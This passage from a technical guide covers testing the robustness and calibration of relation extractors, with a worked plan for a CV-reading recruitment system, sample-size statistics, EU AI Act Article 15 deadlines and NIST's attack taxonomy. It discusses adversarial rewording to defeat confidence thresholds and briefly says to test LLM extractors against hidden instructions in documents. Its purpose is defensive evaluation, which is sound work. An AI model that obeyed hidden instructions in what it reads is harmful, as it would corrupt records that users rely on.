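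Part of the drop comes from comparing one sentence with the worst of about four. Suppose a system is equally likely to get an F1 of 40 or 70 on any sentence, however it is worded. Its average is 55. A group of four sentences takes the lowest of their scores, which is 70 in only one group in 16, so the average group score is about 42. That is a 13-point drop, even though the new wordings are no harder than the old ones. It comes from the system's unpredictability, which matters to a user, rather than from trouble with unfamiliar grammar. An average over all the wordings would separate the two causes, but the main results don't include one.

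The lowest score in a group may also come from a sentence that was labeled incorrectly. Qi and colleagues report that the annotations were over 90% accurate. If one sentence in ten were mislabeled, about a third of the groups of four would contain at least one such sentence (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%), and it would tend to get the lowest score. Anyone who builds such groups for their own system should check the labels more carefully than for an ordinary test. They should also keep the groups the same size, because a larger group has more chances to produce a low score.

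### Withholding uncertain facts

In selective prediction, a system stores an extracted fact only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and it discards the rest or sends them to a person. Selective prediction is evaluated by the precision of the stored facts and by coverage, the share of extracted facts that the system stores.

For example, suppose a set of documents states 1,000 facts, and an extractor reports 1,000, of which 800 are correct.

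| Lowest confidence accepted | Facts stored | Coverage | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 100% | 800 | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| 0.70 | 700 | 70% | 630 | 90% | 63% | 74 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 40% | 384 | 96% | 38% | 55 |

The threshold of 0.70 cuts the error rate in the database from 20% to 10%, but it also withholds 170 correct facts. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the 300 withheld facts would need ten hours. If the reviewer made no mistakes, the database would end up with 800 correct facts and 70 wrong ones. F1 falls as the threshold rises, so it is a poor guide for an operator who minds false facts more than missing ones.

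This works only if correct facts tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A stronger property is calibration, which means that about 80% of the facts with a confidence of 0.80 are correct, and likewise at every other level. To measure it, a tester sorts the facts into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share that is correct:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

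Here n_b is the number of facts in band b and n is the total. If a band has an average confidence of 0.95 and 170 of its 200 facts are correct, the gap is 10 points. If the model is well calibrated, an operator can estimate precision at any threshold from the scores alone; otherwise, someone has to check a sample.

A confidence threshold gives little protection against an attacker. In two examples from the 2021 attack on six extractors, the models gave their wrong answers with over 80% confidence, so a threshold of 0.70 would have let both through. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, but an attacker who knew about the threshold could keep changing words until the model's confidence in the wrong label passed it. A test that doesn't include such an attacker will make the threshold look safer than it is.

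A separate detector for attacked sentences is not an easy solution. In NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also cite a result that no method can reliably recognise text from outside the training distribution when it overlaps with text from within that distribution.

Few studies seem to have directly measured how well relation extractors are calibrated on new sources. But a threshold can fail on a new source even if the model separates related from unrelated pairs equally well there, because precision falls when fewer pairs are related. A threshold that keeps 40% of the true relations and wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs has a precision of 91% if 20% of the pairs are related, but only about 63% if 4% are. The operator should therefore check a few hundred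 facts from each new source and set the threshold again.

### A test plan for a system that reads CVs

Suppose a recruitment agency uses an extractor to read CVs and cover letters. It records each applicant's employers, job titles, degrees and professional licences, and recruiters search these records to decide whom to interview. They may interview the wrong person because of a false record, or overlook a qualified applicant because a record is missing.

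Testing should start with the threat model, because it determines which attacks are worth testing. Applicants write the text, and some have a reason to mislead the system. An applicant who worked for a supplier might truthfully write "I worked with Siemens on a turbine project" in the hope that the system will record Siemens as an employer. If the applicant falsely claims to have worked for Siemens, the extractor makes no error by recording the claim, and only a reference check can expose it. Applicants can't see the model's internals, but if the agency shows them their extracted profiles for correction, they can carry out a black-box attack by changing the wording until the profile improves. If the extractor is a large language model, the test should also include instructions hidden in the document.

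The agency should then draw a random sample of the CVs it has received in recent months. The whole system should process each CV, so that the results include mistakes in finding and linking names. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's rules apply to whole AI systems, while most research tests models alone. Two people should list the facts in each CV without seeing the system's output, and a third should settle their disagreements. Their instructions have to cover doubtful cases, such as whether an internship or a freelance client counts as employment.

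To measure the average over likely changes, the agency makes altered versions of some of the sampled sentences. It should use changes that occur in real CVs, such as typing errors, missing capitals, different phrasing and the names of little-known employers. Readers label the altered sentences mixed with unaltered ones, with "no relation" among the options. The agency then drops any sentence whose correct label has changed, and should report how many it dropped.

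Making the changes harder in steps also helps. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, for a program that labels medical articles by type of study. They replaced medical terms with synonyms, then with other terms of the same kind, and finally also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. At each step they could change 30%, 50% or all of the terms. They assume that the label still applies even after the harshest changes, which in one example turned "colorectal cancer" into "Malignant neoplasm of dome urinary IV". A sentence can still describe a case-control study after such a change, but a relation between two entities is easier to destroy, so the agency would need to check at every step that the relation still holds.

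The attack is a separate test with its own result. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also separates natural changes from designed attacks, and describes measuring both the effort an attack takes and the accuracy that remains. The agency could report how many profile checks an applicant would need before a false employer appeared. The attack should run against the complete system, with any spell checker or confidence threshold switched on, and the testers should know how these defences work. Vassilev and colleagues warn that researchers have often published defences after testing them only against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks later broke them.

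The agency should report precision and recall for each relation, because a good result for job titles can hide a bad one for licences. It should also compare results for applicants whose employers and universities are well known with results for those whose aren't. Extractors tend to miss relations between unfamiliar names, so people who studied or worked abroad could lose more of their records than others. The agency should set the lowest acceptable results before running the test, so that it doesn't choose a standard the system happens to meet.

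### How many examples are enough?

If a system is right on a share p of n randomly chosen examples, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose the system gets 900 of 1,000 facts right. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 1,000), or about 2 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. If only 30 of those facts are licences and the system gets 27 right, its score on licences is also 90%, but the margin is about 11 points. That would put the upper end at 101%, because the formula is unreliable for small samples. The Wilson interval, which corrects for this, runs from 74% to 97%. The agency couldn't tell from this test whether the system misses one licence in thirty or one in four.

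To get a margin of error of 3 points at 90% accuracy, the agency would need about 385 examples of each relation. A random sample may contain very few licences, so the agency would have to look for more CVs that mention them. It should report those results separately or weight them in the overall score, since the extra CVs make licences look more common than they are.

For precision, n is the number of facts the system reported, and for recall it is the number of facts in the text, rather than the number of sentences in either case.

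The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, and altered versions of one sentence are not. If each original has k versions and ρ is the correlation between their results, the sample is worth roughly

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If 250 sentences are each tested in four versions, and results for versions of the same sentence have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 results are equivalent to about 400 independent ones. The margin of error for a score of 90% then grows from 2 to 3 percentage points. Results for facts from the same CV are also correlated, because an odd layout can cause errors in all of them.

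Testing two models on the same sentences makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one model scores 91% and the other 89%, each on 1,000 sentences. If the models were tested on different sentences, the 95% margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about 2.6 points, so chance could explain it. If they were tested on the same sentences, the margin depends on how many sentences only one model gets right. If only the first model is right on 50 sentences and only the second on 30, the margin is 1.96 × √(80 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 1.7 points, and the first model is probably better.

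These margins account only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels or for changes in the CVs from one year to the next.

Monitoring after release deals with the second problem. Each month, reviewers could check 200 random records against their source CVs. At 90% precision, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a fall to 87% could easily go unnoticed in one month. Pooling three months of checks reduces the margin to 2.4 points. Checking stored records can't uncover facts the system missed, so reviewers also need to read some complete CVs. Complaints are a weak substitute for either check because applicants who never get a call rarely find out why.

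The agency can also track measures that don't require labelled data, such as the share of CVs with no employer found, the share of unfamiliar names and the model's average confidence. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to check more records. The agency should rerun the original tests on every new version of the model or its prompt before release.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The agency's system would probably also be subject to the EU AI Act, which sets its strictest requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and resist attempts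 by unauthorised third parties to change its output. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures should address where appropriate.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and set two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I

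Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice among the Annex III areas. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system in use before the date the rules apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

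Whether the rules apply depends on a system's purpose, not its extraction method. An extractor that helps to select job applicants falls in a listed area, whereas the same model used to build a general database of company news probably doesn't. Nolte and colleagues explain that even a system in a listed area counts as high-risk only if it poses a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

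The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than most machine learning research. In Nolte and colleagues' reading, robustness in Article 15 covers unintended causes, such as typing errors or a new style of CV, while deliberate ones fall under cybersecurity. NIST's taxonomy uses the word in almost the opposite sense, to mean worst-case performance, as distinct from accuracy, which is average-case performance. A supplier who calls an extractor "robust" could mean either, and a buyer should ask which.

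Article 15 doesn't set a metric, a minimum score or a list of changes that a system must withstand. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider chooses the accuracy metric and that the law doesn't define "consistent" performance, which they suggest could be defined as a small variance in accuracy over time. They take "appropriate" robustness to mean as resilient as possible, given the system's purpose and the state of the art, but this doesn't provide a threshold to test against either. In principle, a provider could declare 95% accuracy on a test where most pairs are unrelated, even if the system misses most licences.

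Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details, and a provider that follows an officially approved one is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas for which it has requested standards. The original deadline was April 2025, but that October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced special measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

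The two most relevant standards are still drafts. In November 2026, the German standards body, DIN, listed prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, as a draft in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, gives January 2027 as its publication date. The legal dates won't move if the standards are late again, so providers may have to choose their measures before an approved standard exists.

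### What NIST's taxonomy offers

NIST's taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, is voluntary. In a test plan, it mainly helps to make the threat model specific. In its terms, the applicant who rewords a CV carries out an evasion attack, with control over the input and, if the agency shows extracted profiles, query access to the model.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. They also report that results on defences are often impossible to compare, since papers use different assumptions and methods and the field lacks reliable benchmarks. They recommend measuring both accuracy and robustness and plotting one against the other. A defence that improves both is clearly better. If it improves one and harms the other, the operator has to decide which matters more. For the recruitment agency, that means deciding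 whether it is worse to extract false employers or to miss real ones.
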